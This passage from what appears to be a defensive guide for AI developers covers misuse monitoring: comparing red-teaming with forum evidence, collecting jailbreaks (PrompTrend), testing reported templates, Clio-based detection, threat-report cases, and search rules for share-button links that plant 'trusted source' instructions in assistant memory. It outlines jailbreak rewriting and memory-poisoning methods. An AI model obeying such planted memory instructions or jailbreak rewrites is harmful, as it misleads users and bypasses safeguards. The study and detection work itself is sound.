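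*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) connects field evidence to laboratory testing more directly. To test AI agents that operate phone apps, the researchers took 144 examples of misuse from violations that officials and the media had disclosed, and sorted them into six categories and 34 subcategories. The published cases seldom gave enough detail to carry out, so the researchers had a language model fill in particulars such as which app to use, which produced 2,400 candidate tests. They could then be fairly confident that people had attempted something like each task, but they could not learn how often, because authorities publish only some of the cases they catch.

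Neither of these newer papers repeats the DeepMind count, so they cannot show whether the mix of goals has changed since early 2024.

### What red-teaming does better

Forum evidence appears only after a model has been released, people have tried it, and enough of them have written about it for an analyst to notice. A red team can find a problem earlier, while the developer can still fix it before anyone gets hurt. However, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) warns that red-team results may no longer hold once the company has updated the model.

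Red-teaming is also far better suited to rare and severe harms. Suppose an analyst reads 20,000 threads drawn at random and finds none in which anyone seeks help with a weapon. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 20,000. Among the 97,895 threads in the Cambridge sample, that would allow for

97,895 × 3/20,000 = about 15 threads.

Fifteen threads about weapons would be serious, even though fifteen more about spam would hardly matter. A developer's own staff can test whether the model would help with weapons, so the developer should not wait to read about a case on a forum.

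Expert red teams may also find weaknesses that skilled forum members never post. Dupont and colleagues caution that members probably keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves, so their posts may contain only what everyone already knows. Some posts come from police and security companies, whose undercover accounts have to join in to be believed.

Laboratory tests can measure how much effort misuse takes if their designers plan for it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes an exercise in which testers work through a set of harmful requests, moving on when an answer scores highly enough. They may use anything that a novice could, including black markets and jailbreaks from social media, and they may pick the easiest requests first. The developer can then estimate the effort behind each harmful answer. Because the testers have these advantages, the estimate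 should, if anything, be too low. The exercise cannot show how many novices would make the effort.

Developers could also bring in people who work in marketing and SEO. *Reality Check* (2025) distinguishes expert red-teaming from public red-teaming, in which ordinary people try a system and may find uses that specialists did not expect. A few SEO practitioners, paid to spend a week with an unreleased model, would probably think of different uses than security researchers would.

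Outsiders can't easily compare what red teams find with what forum members do, because developers have good reason to keep some red-team results private. OpenAI notes that publishing a little-known jailbreak may help the people it is trying to stop. Developers' own staff, both those who test models and those who read forums, therefore have to do much of the comparison.

### Who is missing from the forums

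Hughes and colleagues took their data from forums that anyone can join, so it leaves out invite-only groups, organised gangs and people who talk only in private. They acknowledge that some communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube, which would make the forums less important than they were.

Dupont and colleagues provide a partial check on this, because 73 of their 163 threads came from XSS and Exploit.in, which vet their members or admit them by invitation. Members there were also curious about AI, often sceptical of it and inclined to use mainstream tools. But the team excluded threads about using AI to invest in cryptocurrency automatically, which it judged to be mostly bait for gullible readers. Excluding them was sensible for research on hackers, but it removed some of the material most like a get-rich-quick course. BlackHatWorld, a forum for SEO practitioners, was one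 of the 21 forums on the team's list, but at most nine of the threads could have come from it.

Hughes does not name the forums in the Cambridge collection, so some may be ones that the other two teams also studied. The agreement between the three studies is encouraging, but they may not be fully independent.

The other serious limit is that findings can quickly become outdated. The Cambridge data end on 10 July 2026, before the release of the strongest models of late 2026. The finding that forum members made little use of AI for programming held until December 2025 but was out of date within weeks. The finding that agents have hardly changed the logistics of cybercrime could also become outdated. The conclusions about money will probably hold for longer, because a better model does not create more buyers for the same e-book.

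The table compares the methods for the five classes of technique described earlier, and for two kinds of misuse that could fall into any of them.

| Kind of misuse | Red-teaming | Reading open forums | News reports and official cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass content | Shows that the model will write it, but not how much people publish | Good for methods, complaints and claimed earnings | Large or embarrassing cases only |
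| Getting round refusals | Good, and possible before release | Good for published jailbreaks and how long users say they last | Poor, mostly researchers' demonstrations |
| Getting round account limits | Little or nothing | Good for adverts, prices and complaints about scams | Occasional investigations |
| Evading outside detection | Only if testers imitate the other platform's defences | Good for methods and complaints about bans | Occasional cases, usually after a security company investigates |
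| Planted text | Good for whether an assistant can be swayed | Early experiments and unchecked claims of success | Cases that somebody has traced to their source |
| Rare and severe harm | The best of the three | Very unlikely to show it | Only after an attempt or an injury |
| Skilled people's private methods | May find the same weakness independently | Poor until someone leaks or sells the method | Only when someone is caught |

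## Getting access to communities and collecting posts

Anyone can read a public SEO forum, but to read the posts in a $99 membership, an analyst has to pay the seller, accept the group's terms and decide whether to disclose their employer. The table lists seven ways to get access, from least to most intrusive. The entries are judgements, because nobody has compared these methods side by side.

| Means of access | Coverage | Delay | Cost | Legal exposure | Bias |
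|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts and code repositories | Open trade channels and packaged tools | Hours | Staff time | Low | Authors post what they are happy to give away |
| Sellers' free teasers | Sales pages, free groups, mailing lists | Days | Staff time | Low | Inflated claims and ageing methods |
| Licensed research datasets | Cybercrime forums, with years of history | Months | A university partner | Low, within the licence | Mostly open forums, few ordinary marketers |
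| Commercial intelligence suppliers | Cybercrime forums and chat channels, some of them closed | Days or weeks | A contract | Medium, because the buyer answers for its own use of the data | Alarming findings sell |
| Members who report voluntarily | Any group with a willing member | Unpredictable | Rewards and checking | Low, unless the member breaks a promise of secrecy | Grudges, and silence about the best methods |
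| Openly paid membership | One group's posts, lessons and calls | None after joining | $59 to $184 a month in the groups described earlier | Medium: contract and copyright | The owner may refuse, and members may be careful |
| Undercover membership | Also groups that would turn a developer away | Weeks, while the account gains trust | Fees, legal advice and a lot of staff time | High | A quiet newcomer sees only what newcomers see |

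Public posts and teasers reach further than their price suggests, because marketers publish so much, including the whole method behind the CiteMET share buttons.

The best-known research dataset is CrimeBB, which Hughes and colleagues searched. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre builds it by scraping forums (copying their pages automatically). According to a book chapter by Wilson and others, it covered over 4.6 million users of 34 forums, in five languages. The centre has shared data with almost 500 academics at more than 100 universities, according to its *A decade of data sharing* (2025).

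An AI developer can't buy access to CrimeBB, because the centre licenses it only to academics. A developer could instead fund a university study and receive the findings while the posts stayed with the university. Clayton, one of the centre's founders, tells applicants that their purpose must be to tackle cybercrime, so this arrangement would suit a study of SEO fraud better than one of lawful marketers.

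Companies can buy from commercial suppliers, but Hughes and colleagues warn that security firms have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. A buyer should therefore ask how many posts each claim is based on and how the supplier got them.

Reports from members may be the best source of information from inside a paid community, but members have reasons to keep quiet. Someone who tells OpenAI about a working jailbreak may be admitting to the "unsolicited safety testing" that its policy forbids. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) describes security researchers who found flaws and kept them secret for fear of legal trouble. The paper suggests that companies pledge not to threaten people who act in good faith. An AI developer could similarly promise not to ban members for the tests they report.

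### PrompTrend, an automated collector

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) describes software that collects jailbreaks and similar attacks from public sources. The software checked three Reddit forums, GitHub, public Discord servers, X and some security forums every hour. It scored each post against a list of 127 security terms, and a language model then judged the high-scoring posts.

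The researchers write that this reduced about 2.1 million posts a day to 43,000 candidates, of which 2,800 qualified for a detailed assessment. Yet their dataset for January to May 2025 started with only 352 items. The team could read 312 of these, and removing near-duplicates left 198. The researchers do not explain the gap between the 2,800 and the 198, so the filtering figures are a poor basis for deciding how many analysts to hire.

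The software gave each item a risk score from 0 to 100, with equal weight for potential harm, technical sophistication and popularity in the community. No item scored above 47. At first, items with the highest scores succeeded less often than those just below them. After the researchers redrew the boundaries between risk bands, items in the higher band succeeded more often. They report 78% accuracy in telling low-risk from moderate-risk items, but that figure may overstate the score's accuracy if they chose the new boundaries using the same items. A score that gives weight to sophistication would also rank AkiraBot's polite requests for sales messages near the bottom.

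To test the items, the team applied 71 kinds of rewriting and sent the results to nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. Some rewrites exploited a model's tendency to help people in distress, and others disguised the wording to get past filters. The models refused 52.9% of the attempts, gave partial or ambiguous answers to 44.9%, and produced harmful content in 2.0%.

| Source | Items | Share of items | Attempts that succeeded | Average attempts per success |
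|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 42.9% | 2.8% | 36 |
| Reddit | 62 | 31.3% | 2.1% | 48 |
| GitHub | 36 | 18.2% | 1.3% | 77 |
| Security forums | 15 | 7.6% | 1.7% | 59 |

None of the 198 items came from X. The paper describes Discord's 42.9% as a share of "first-seen jailbreaks", but the researchers took a snapshot and had not yet tracked items across platforms. The percentage shows where the software found the items, which depends partly on which servers it monitored. They may have appeared elsewhere first.

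### What the success rates mean for an analyst's workload

It would be easy to read 2.8% as meaning that 97 of every 100 Discord posts are harmless. But the figure is a share of attempts, and each item went through

71 rewrites × 9 models = 639 attempts.

A 2.8% success rate works out to about 18 successes for the average Discord item. That average may reflect a few items that worked often and others that never did, or most items working occasionally. An analyst would need the results for each item to know how many posts deserved attention.

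The ambiguous answers are a bigger burden than the successes. At the overall rate, each item would produce

639 × 0.449 = 287 ambiguous answers.

If a person needed a minute to judge each one, a single item would take almost five hours, and all 198 would take about 950 hours, or roughly half a working year. Collecting posts takes little time by comparison. An analyst can avoid most of the judging by first trying each item a few times, as its author wrote it, on the models the company currently sells.

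Elsewhere the paper gives much higher success rates, 11.3% for low-risk items and 16.9% for moderate-risk ones. These are based on 22,152 tests, which is exactly 312 × 71. Perhaps each test covered all nine models and counted as a success if any of them complied, which would reconcile the two sets of figures. It would also mean that the team tested the duplicates. The paper doesn't explain how the rates were calculated, so anyone who quotes them should specify what they count.

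The ranking of sources also depended on the model. Discord items succeeded in 3.9% of attempts on Anthropic's models and 1.6% on OpenAI's, while GitHub items succeeded more often on OpenAI's. The differences are small and all nine models are now old, so each developer would have to measure the ranking on its own models.

A more basic limitation for someone who follows marketers is that PrompTrend's search terms come from security checklists, and a marketer explaining how to fill 600 suburb pages uses none of that vocabulary. Replacing the word list with a language model only partly solves the problem. When Hughes and colleagues had a model pick out threads about coding with AI, about eight in ten of its choices were relevant, but it almost always put them in the wrong subcategory. They concluded that such a tool mostly finds what its user already knows to ask for. An analyst should therefore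 read some unfiltered posts too.

### Computer-access law and terms of service

The US Department of Justice's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020) is a good starting point on the law. It was written for security staff who visit forums where people plan computer crimes and trade stolen data, and it covers only US federal criminal law. According to the department, someone who reads and saves openly posted messages without replying faces "practically no risk of federal criminal liability". Using an invented name does not normally change this, as long as the forum issued the login. Using a stolen password may be a crime, and using a real person's identity can also lead to legal trouble.

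The legal risk rises as the analyst participates more. General questions add little risk, but a post that seems to ask someone to commit a crime adds a lot. An analyst who gives technical advice knowing it will help a member break into a network could be guilty of aiding the crime. The department recommends written rules of engagement that a lawyer has checked, and records of what the analyst did and why. Without these, investigators may struggle to tell the analyst apart from other forum members.

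In an ordinary marketing group, an analyst is more likely to break a contract than to help someone commit a crime. *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) covers 130 projects and incidents experienced by 36 researchers in the US and the UK. These researchers mentioned contract law, including terms of service, more often than any other legal risk.

In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors that breaking a website's terms, or using a pseudonym on a social network that forbids them, is not enough by itself for federal charges. The department has since moved the announcement to its archive, so a lawyer should confirm that the policy still applies. Even if it does, a host can still close the account and an owner can still sue. The policy also protects good-faith security research, but it defines this as testing for, investigating or correcting security flaws,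 which does not obviously include reading marketers' posts on Skool.

British law offers researchers less protection. In May 2026, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* described a proposed legal defence that would cover only the roughly 300 accredited researchers, and only when they scan internet-facing systems. It would not help an analyst who entered a closed forum without permission.

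### Copyright, personal data and payment

Paying for membership lets an analyst use a course, but usually not copy it. Copyright generally protects the wording of a lesson but not the method it teaches, so an analyst can describe the method in their own words and save only the extract needed to recognise it. Downloading the whole course is riskier and seldom necessary. Breaking a copy-protection system to do so could violate a separate US law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. That law has a temporary exemption for good-faith security research, but some of the researchers whom Pisaniello and colleagues describe were still worried despite it.

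Posts also contain personal data, often including the names of clients who never joined the group. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, can apply to a company outside the EU that monitors people inside it. In July, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, issued guidelines on scraping data to train AI. These apply to community monitoring only by analogy. The law firm Sidley's summary, *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), explains that people do not consent to scraping by making information public.

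The more promising legal basis is "legitimate interests". The company has to identify a genuine interest, show that it needs the data, and check that people's rights do not outweigh that interest. The safeguards the EDPB lists include leaving out certain kinds of data and collecting only what is freely accessible, so a developer would find it easier to justify collecting posts from a public forum than from a paid group. According to Reed Smith, another law firm, a company may not have to notify each person if that would be disproportionate, but it still has to publish a privacy notice and let people opt out. Sidley adds that a company that buys posts from a supplier remains responsible for how it uses them.

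British law now has a separate basis for processing personal data for purposes such as preventing crime, which the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains in *Recognised legitimate interest* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Pre-Approved* describes the condition as covering processing necessary to detect, investigate or prevent crime, or to catch or prosecute offenders. That is a poor fit for collecting posts from these communities, because publishing 600 thin web pages may break Google's rules, but that doesn't make it a crime. Even a company that can use the basis must tell people about the processing and respect their right to object, according to Hunton.

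Paying a seller raises both ethical and legal questions. One $97 subscription would add less than 0.1% to the income of a group with the 1,554 members that GenHQ claims, so it would do little to sustain the business. But buying a made-to-order jailbreak from one person on Telegram gives the seller a reason to find another jailbreak. The Department of Justice also warns that buyers on criminal markets may receive nothing or may fund further crimes. Under US sanctions law, a company can face a civil penalty for paying a sanctioned person even if it didn't know who they were, and it can't check the identity of an anonymous seller. A sensible rule would be to pay for membership only where the owner is identifiable, and not to buy jailbreaks or resold accounts.

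### The Cambridge team's ethics procedure

Hughes and colleagues studied people who had not agreed to take part and might suffer if anyone identified them. Their department's ethics committee approved the project. The researchers considered the possible harm to forum members, the forums and themselves, and made mental health support available because some of the material was disturbing. They did not try to identify anyone, published no forum names, and altered every quotation because a reader could otherwise find the author by searching for the exact words.

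The posts stayed on an encrypted server that only the project's researchers could use. To classify threads, the team ran a language model on its own machines instead of sending the posts to a cloud service. Other academics can obtain the data under a licence between their institution and the University of Cambridge.

A developer can copy most of this, but altering quotations would remove the distinctive wording that analysts need to trace a technique. The developer should keep the exact quotations in a restricted file and use altered ones in reports that circulate more widely. A team that uses a language model to sort posts should also allow for posts that contain instructions aimed at the model.

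Hughes and colleagues' justification for working without consent is harder for a developer to use. They relied on guidelines from the British Society of Criminology, which allow researchers to waive consent when they study publicly accessible communities, particularly if they are looking for collective patterns. A paid group is not publicly accessible. The Cambridge researchers were also not trying to establish whether anyone had committed a crime, whereas a developer may use what it reads to close someone's account. The developer should have someone outside the monitoring team approve the collection, ideally someone with the authority to refuse.

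### Whether to enter closed groups

For *Crime VIP*, Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil went undercover on a Russian- and English-language hacking forum that admits people by invitation or for a fee. Using one account from an industry partner, they copied about 1.3 million posts between July 2020 and August 2025, the oldest from 2005. They had ethics approval and did not tell the person controlling access to the forum, who would have closed the account. This filled a gap, because CrimeBB contained only open forums.

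Their ethics rules forbade any interaction, which limited what they saw. One part of the forum was open only to people whom other members had vouched for, and some posts elsewhere were hidden from anyone who had not posted enough. The hidden posts made up only about 0.5% of the collection, but they may have been among the most useful. Skool groups can restrict access in a similar way. In Herk's group, members need twenty likes to open the course on running an agency. An analyst who stayed silent would never get them, and earning them would mean writing posts that other members believed came from a colleague.

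The argument for joining paid communities is that public evidence leaves out what members most carefully hide. In 2023, for example, Discord users kept their jailbreaks off public sites for months. But unlike hacking forums, paid marketing communities don't exist largely to support crime. Their members pay partly for a place to discuss clients, prices and failures with people in the same position. They would reasonably object if they found that a company whose tools they depend on had been taking notes on those discussions.

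Even a careful analyst would suspect many innocent people. Suppose that 22 of a group's 1,100 members bend AI tools, and that an analyst correctly flags 20 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the others (all invented figures). The number of wrongly flagged members would be

1,078 × 0.05 = 54,

so nearly three-quarters of the 74 people on the list would have done nothing wrong. For this reason a developer should use posts to learn about methods and should never ban someone merely for belonging to a group or discussing a technique.

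Joining openly avoids deception and will sometimes work. Some owners would probably welcome a member from an AI company because it would help them sell. Members would be more guarded, but the lessons and templates would be the same, and an analyst needs those to recognise a workflow that hundreds of people may load. Undercover membership is hard to justify to investigate spam or GEO. It makes more sense when there is specific evidence that a group is planning serious harm, but in that case the developer should be talking to the police.

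### A collection plan for one analyst

The plan below takes about 13 hours a week, which leaves most of the analyst's time for classifying and checking what they find. The times and limits are suggestions.

| Source | Frequency | Hours a week | What to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty SEO blogs, public forums and video channels | Twice a week | 5 | Method, date, link and a short extract |
| Code repositories and plugin directories | Weekly | 2 | Default wording and date of the first version |
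| Five free groups and their owners' mailing lists | Weekly | 3 | Advertised methods and templates |
| Reports from members | Reply within two working days | 2 | The report, with the member's contact details kept separately |
| A university partner or supplier | Quarterly | 1 on average | Findings and counts, without raw posts |
| One paid group, joined openly | For a month, and only to answer a written question | Taken from the other sources | Notes and signatures, with no copies of courses |

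Each week the analyst should read about 50 posts from these sources in the order they appeared, without a keyword filter, because a filter would miss methods that nobody has named yet.

The analyst should delete full posts after 180 days unless they belong to an open case. A shorter limit could erase the first posts about a technique that spreads slowly. The packaged code for the share buttons, for example, came 134 days after Yesilyurt's post. The analyst can keep the signature, the first-seen date and the kind of community for longer, after checking that they don't identify anyone. Gasmi and colleagues replaced each username with the same code every time it appeared. This lets an analyst follow a persistent account without keeping its name in the working file, although the code may still count as personal data.

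A source should lose its place if the analyst reads 300 of its posts, chosen without regard to content, and finds no new technique. By the rule of thumb used earlier for rare harms, the true rate is then probably below

3 ÷ 300 = 1%,

and the time would be better spent on a different source. The analyst should leave a group at once if staying would mean getting round an access control, impersonating a real person or helping someone to misuse a model. After six months the manager should ask whether the posts have led to any test or fix that the company's own records would not have prompted. If there have been none, the company should end the collection and delete the posts.

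## Testing reports and finding the same behaviour in usage data

A post shows only that somebody claims to have done something with an AI tool. An analyst can check whether the claim is true and important in four steps: decide whether it is relevant, test it on current models, estimate its harm and reach, and look for the same behaviour in usage data (the provider's own records of accounts, requests and outputs). Searching usage data comes last because it intrudes most on customers, and the earlier steps should eliminate most posts.

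Take an invented post from a $99 membership:

> My template turns one dentist's website into 40 forum posts from happy patients. ChatGPT and Claude both write them without refusals. It costs $29, and I've sold 60 so far.

### Choosing the posts worth testing

A post is relevant if its claims, if true, would give the company something to fix, search for or pass on to someone else. The dentist post is relevant because the patients are made up and anyone with $29 can repeat the trick, but a complaint that the chatbot has become lazy is not.

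Relevant posts are rare, which makes automatic sorting less accurate than people expect. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 collected posts matter. A classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It returns

100 × 0.90 = 90 relevant posts

and

9,900 × 0.05 = 495 false alarms.

Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are right. The table shows what happens when one of these invented figures changes.

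| Change | Relevant posts flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| The classifier catches every relevant post | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| It wrongly flags 1% of the rest, not 5% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1,000 of the 10,000 posts matter, not 100 | 900 | 450 | 67% |

Cutting false alarms or choosing a source with a higher share of relevant posts changes the result far more than catching the last few relevant posts, which has little effect. A buyer therefore learns very little from a seller's claim that a classifier is "90% accurate".

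Even the classifier in the first row saves work. At three minutes a post, an analyst would need 500 hours to read all 10,000 posts, but about 29 hours to read the 585 it flags. The danger is that somebody will report those 585 flags as the number of worrying posts that month, which would be almost six times the true figure.

### The Cambridge classifier test

Hughes and colleagues used a language model as a classifier of this kind to find threads about vibe coding. It took four days to give each of their 97,895 threads one of five labels. It labelled 95,292 threads "other" and gave the remaining 2,603 one of four labels about vibe coding. Two of those four labels were for people who said vibe coding had changed how they worked or got them past an obstacle.

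The researchers estimated that roughly 80% of the flagged threads were relevant, so about 520 were false alarms. If nearly all the threads marked "other" were irrelevant, the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the irrelevant threads, a tenth of the rate in the invented example.

The team had checked 100 threads before the full run and found the results acceptable, but the sample was too small to show that the finer labels were almost always wrong. At the full run's rates, 100 random threads would contain about three flagged ones, and probably none with either of the two rarest labels. The check mostly showed that the model could recognise an irrelevant thread. Reading 50 threads from each label would have been a much better test.

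The flagged threads gave a misleading picture of the forums. Some far more common uses of AI did not appear in them. A more accurate classifier would also have missed those uses, because the researchers had asked it only about vibe coding. A reader might easily have trusted the flagged threads, because they were longer and more detailed than the others and looked more relevant at first sight.

Random sampling therefore has to run alongside any classifier. When Hughes and colleagues extended their data into 2026, they again drew other samples in addition to the one selected by the model. An analyst who reads 50 unfiltered posts a week, as suggested earlier, will have read 1,300 in six months. If 1% of posts are relevant, that sample will contain about 13 of them, and the analyst can check how many the classifier flagged. If it flagged six, it probably catches far fewer than 90% of relevant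 posts. Thirteen posts are too few for a precise figure, and both the sample and the classifier could still miss a very rare method.

### Testing the claim on current models

The analyst should first run the dentist template as the seller supplied it, about 20 times on each model the company currently offers, using new accounts with no memory of earlier conversations. The team needs to decide beforehand what counts as success. Here it could be a post that a reader would take for a real patient's and that is not labelled as an advert or an example.

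The analyst should also make the same request in one plain sentence. If the template produces fake patient testimonials in 19 of 20 attempts and the plain request produces them in 18, the template isn't getting past a refusal. The company then has a bigger problem, because its model writes fake testimonials for anyone who asks, and blocking this template would not help. If the plain request works only twice, the template probably does get past a refusal, and the analyst should find out which part of it makes the difference.

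For three models, the comparison requires

20 attempts × 2 versions × 3 models = 120 answers,

or about two hours of reading at a minute each.

A template that fails every time in testing may still work occasionally. If it fails in all 20 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 15% (3 in 20), by the rule of thumb used earlier. At that rate, it would succeed about once every seven attempts, and someone whose workflow retries automatically would hardly notice the failures.

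Some methods also work only as part of a larger workflow, which may add its own instructions or split a job across several requests. If members bought the whole workflow, the analyst should test all of it. The analyst should also record the date and the exact model, because an update can change the result.

The test should stop once the model has answered. To learn whether a forum's moderators would notice the fake patients, the analyst would have to publish them and deceive the forum's readers. The analyst also should not test a competitor's model without permission, because that would probably break the competitor's rules. Sending the competitor the post is simpler.

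### Estimating harm and reach

If all 60 buyers used the template once, they would produce

60 × 40 = 2,400 fake posts.

If only a third of them used it, the total would be 800. The real total could be lower if the seller exaggerated the sales, or higher if buyers with several clients run the template every month, so the analyst should record a low and a high estimate with the reasons for each.

The harm from each post is modest. A patient may choose a worse dentist, and honest dentists may lose some business. The analyst should judge harm separately from reach, because a combined score could rank a very popular nuisance above a rare method that might injure someone.

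Anthropic measures the reach of influence operations with the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Content in Category One stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. The scale suits propaganda, which has to spread to be effective, but it would underrate much commercial abuse. For example, AkiraBot's operators sent each business owner a separate sales message and could make money even if no recipient passed it on.

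### What to look for in usage data

If the template works and could do appreciable harm, staff have a reason to check whether customers are using it. Searching for its default wording will quickly find exact copies but miss versions that buyers have rewritten. Staff can also search for the behaviour, in this case batches of first-person praise for a named local business.

Developers should compare the weeks before the template went on sale with the weeks after. If 28 accounts fit the description before and 30 did after, the template has probably made little difference, however many copies the seller claims to have sold.

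Finding nothing in the usage data does not prove that nobody uses the method. Buyers may prefer another company's model, or reach this one through a reseller who mixes their requests with other people's. Some business customers also have agreements that the provider will keep no record of their requests.

### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built Clio to find patterns that its staff had not thought to search for, and now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it worked at launch:

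1. A Claude model extracts features from each conversation. Some are simple, such as the language or the number of turns. Another is a short summary of what the user wanted, which the model has to write without private details.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
3. Claude reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description.
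4. Claude arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can open a broad heading such as "Writing" and find a narrower one about formulaic SEO content.
5. Privacy rules remove groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and Claude removes any whose description still contains private information.

Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it can bring together requests that share few words. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost only $48.81 at 2024 prices.

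To test Clio's grouping, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known subjects. Clio put 94% under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. With a similar number of conversations on harmful or unethical subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to write realistic examples. People also compared 200 real conversations with Clio's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the faulty summaries left out part of a long conversation that covered several topics.

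The privacy measures did well in a test on 5,000 conversations. An AI auditor found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The auditor had correctly judged 98% of a deliberately difficult set of examples, so the 1.5% is only approximate.

None of these tests measured how often Clio finds a spam network. Putting a conversation under the right subject is a different task from noticing that 200 accounts belong to one person. Anthropic could measure Clio's detection rate by creating dummy networks of different sizes, mixing their conversations with real ones, and counting how many networks the staff found. Tamkin and colleagues report no such test. They also warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because it needs many similar conversations to form a group.

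### The SEO spam network of 2024

Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter announcement of the tool, describes a network of automated accounts that staff found in late September 2024. The accounts used similar prompts to generate SEO spam. Tamkin and colleagues add that the operators used the free version of Claude, and that the conversations formed one large group in which many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic.

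This was a harmful pattern in the sense used earlier. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, since listing keywords is routine SEO work, but an unusual number of accounts were used to request keywords on the same topic. The operators may have used so many accounts because each free account has a usage limit, though Anthropic does not give this as the reason.

A few authorised employees then examined the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. Anthropic says it does not automatically punish users based on Clio's groups. That is wise, because thirty students with the same marketing assignment could produce a very similar group. Neither description of the case explains how the staff ruled out an innocent explanation. They might have checked whether the accounts were opened within minutes of one another, or whether requests arrived faster than a person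 can type.

Anthropic also does not say how many accounts were involved, what the operators did with the keywords, or whether the operators came back. The case is good evidence that grouping conversations can expose a network that reviewing them one by one would miss, but it does not show how much spam the removal prevented.

Clio also helped with account limits. It drew attention to heavy traffic from several accounts, and investigators found that the owners were reselling access to Claude.

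### What later threat reports add

Anthropic and OpenAI have since published reports on people they have banned. Most of the cases involve espionage, fraud or politics, but a few are similar enough to ordinary marketing to be useful here.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that ran more than 100 social media accounts for paying political clients. Claude wrote the comments and decided when each account should like, share or ignore a post. The investigators combined Clio, classifiers and a method that summarises conversations and then summarises the summaries. One of the ten cases in OpenAI's June 2025 report was comment spam, apparently from the Philippines.

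In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had banned a French digital advertising agency, LKM Company, which had used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites. The agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Its prompts always required the same output format, exact lengths, and three or four links to other pages on the same site. It designed the articles to raise the sites' standing with search engines. An SEO practitioner would recognise these methods, although the articles were political. Investigators connected the sites through their shared hosting and saw nearly identical articles appear on them within three minutes. Few real readers seem to have responded, and Anthropic does not report whether the sites rose in search results.

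A smaller case in the same report is even closer to what marketers do. A Kenyan marketer had Claude write batches of exactly 50 posts meant to look like spontaneous comments from the public. Some praised a government minister. Others promoted retail brands, using the same template word for word, with a link in every fifth post. A search for the template could have found both kinds of post, but a search for political content would have missed the retail promotions.

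Anthropic learned of the Kenyan operation from OpenAI, which had seen someone return after a ban. Such tips are increasingly necessary. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that more of the people it was banning appeared to use several companies' models.

The dating-app case shows that a provider may see little of an operation even when it holds every message. An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, the studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 characters on these apps and produce about 2.36 million messages for at least 25,000 people. Users had to pay to continue once their free messages ran out. The studio also hired real people for video calls, which helped convince users that everyone else was real.

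According to Anthropic, the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and nobody could see the deception in any exchange. The studio also told its characters never to admit they were automated, but this was a weak clue because the developer of an honest role-play app might also tell its characters to stay in role. Recognising the fraud required knowing what the apps' advertising promised.

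A practitioner community could supply that kind of outside information, but these cases do not show that one did. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says that leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, partners and open sources. The company found the French agency while investigating influence operations in the region, and the Kenyan marketer through OpenAI. It does not say how it found the dating apps. It also reports that one person behind an influence operation was building a course to teach others the workflow. A team monitoring paid courses might have found that course if it went on sale.

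OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists scams, covert influence operations and one case of "virtual targeting", but has no heading for marketing. Developers choose which cases to publish, so this absence does not show that commercial spam has become less common.

### Turning a known technique into a search rule

Once somebody has described a technique, staff can often search for it with a simple rule. Microsoft published three such rules for AI share buttons, which ask an assistant to remember a website as a trusted source. The rules search emails, Teams messages and the links that employees have clicked. Each selects links to a major AI assistant whose prefilled request contains at least one of these words: "remember", "memory", "trusted", "authoritative", "future", "citation" or "cite".

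These words also appear in harmless requests. A teacher might send colleagues a link that asks an assistant to summarise an article about the future of schools, and a librarian might send one that asks it to cite its sources. Both links would match the rules, though neither asks the assistant to remember anything. Microsoft does not say what share of matches was harmless, so a company that adopts the rules should read a random sample of its own matches before drawing conclusions from the total.

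If the rule were stricter and required a memory word ("remember" or "memory") together with one of the other five words, it would no longer match the teacher's and the librarian's links, but it would also miss two of the seven example prompts that Microsoft printed. One of those two is the most aggressive of the seven. It puts a company's sales copy into the assistant's memory and uses none of the other five words.

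The rules have several blind spots:

- They can miss instructions that use other words or another language.
- They cannot read a prefilled request that is hidden behind a shortened link.
- They miss people who click a button on a web page, unless a company also applies them to its web traffic or browser records, as Microsoft suggests.
- They search a week of records by default and 30 days at most, while an assistant may keep a memory for much longer.
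- They show that a link existed or that someone clicked it, but not that the assistant saved the instruction.

The assistant's provider is in a better position because it receives the prefilled request wherever the link came from and knows whether the assistant then saved a memory. It could look for conversations that open with a prefilled request about a website and end with a saved memory naming the same site. This rule would work in any language, but it would also match some conversations in which people wanted the assistant to remember a site, so the provider would need to check a sample.

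### The privacy cost of searching usage data

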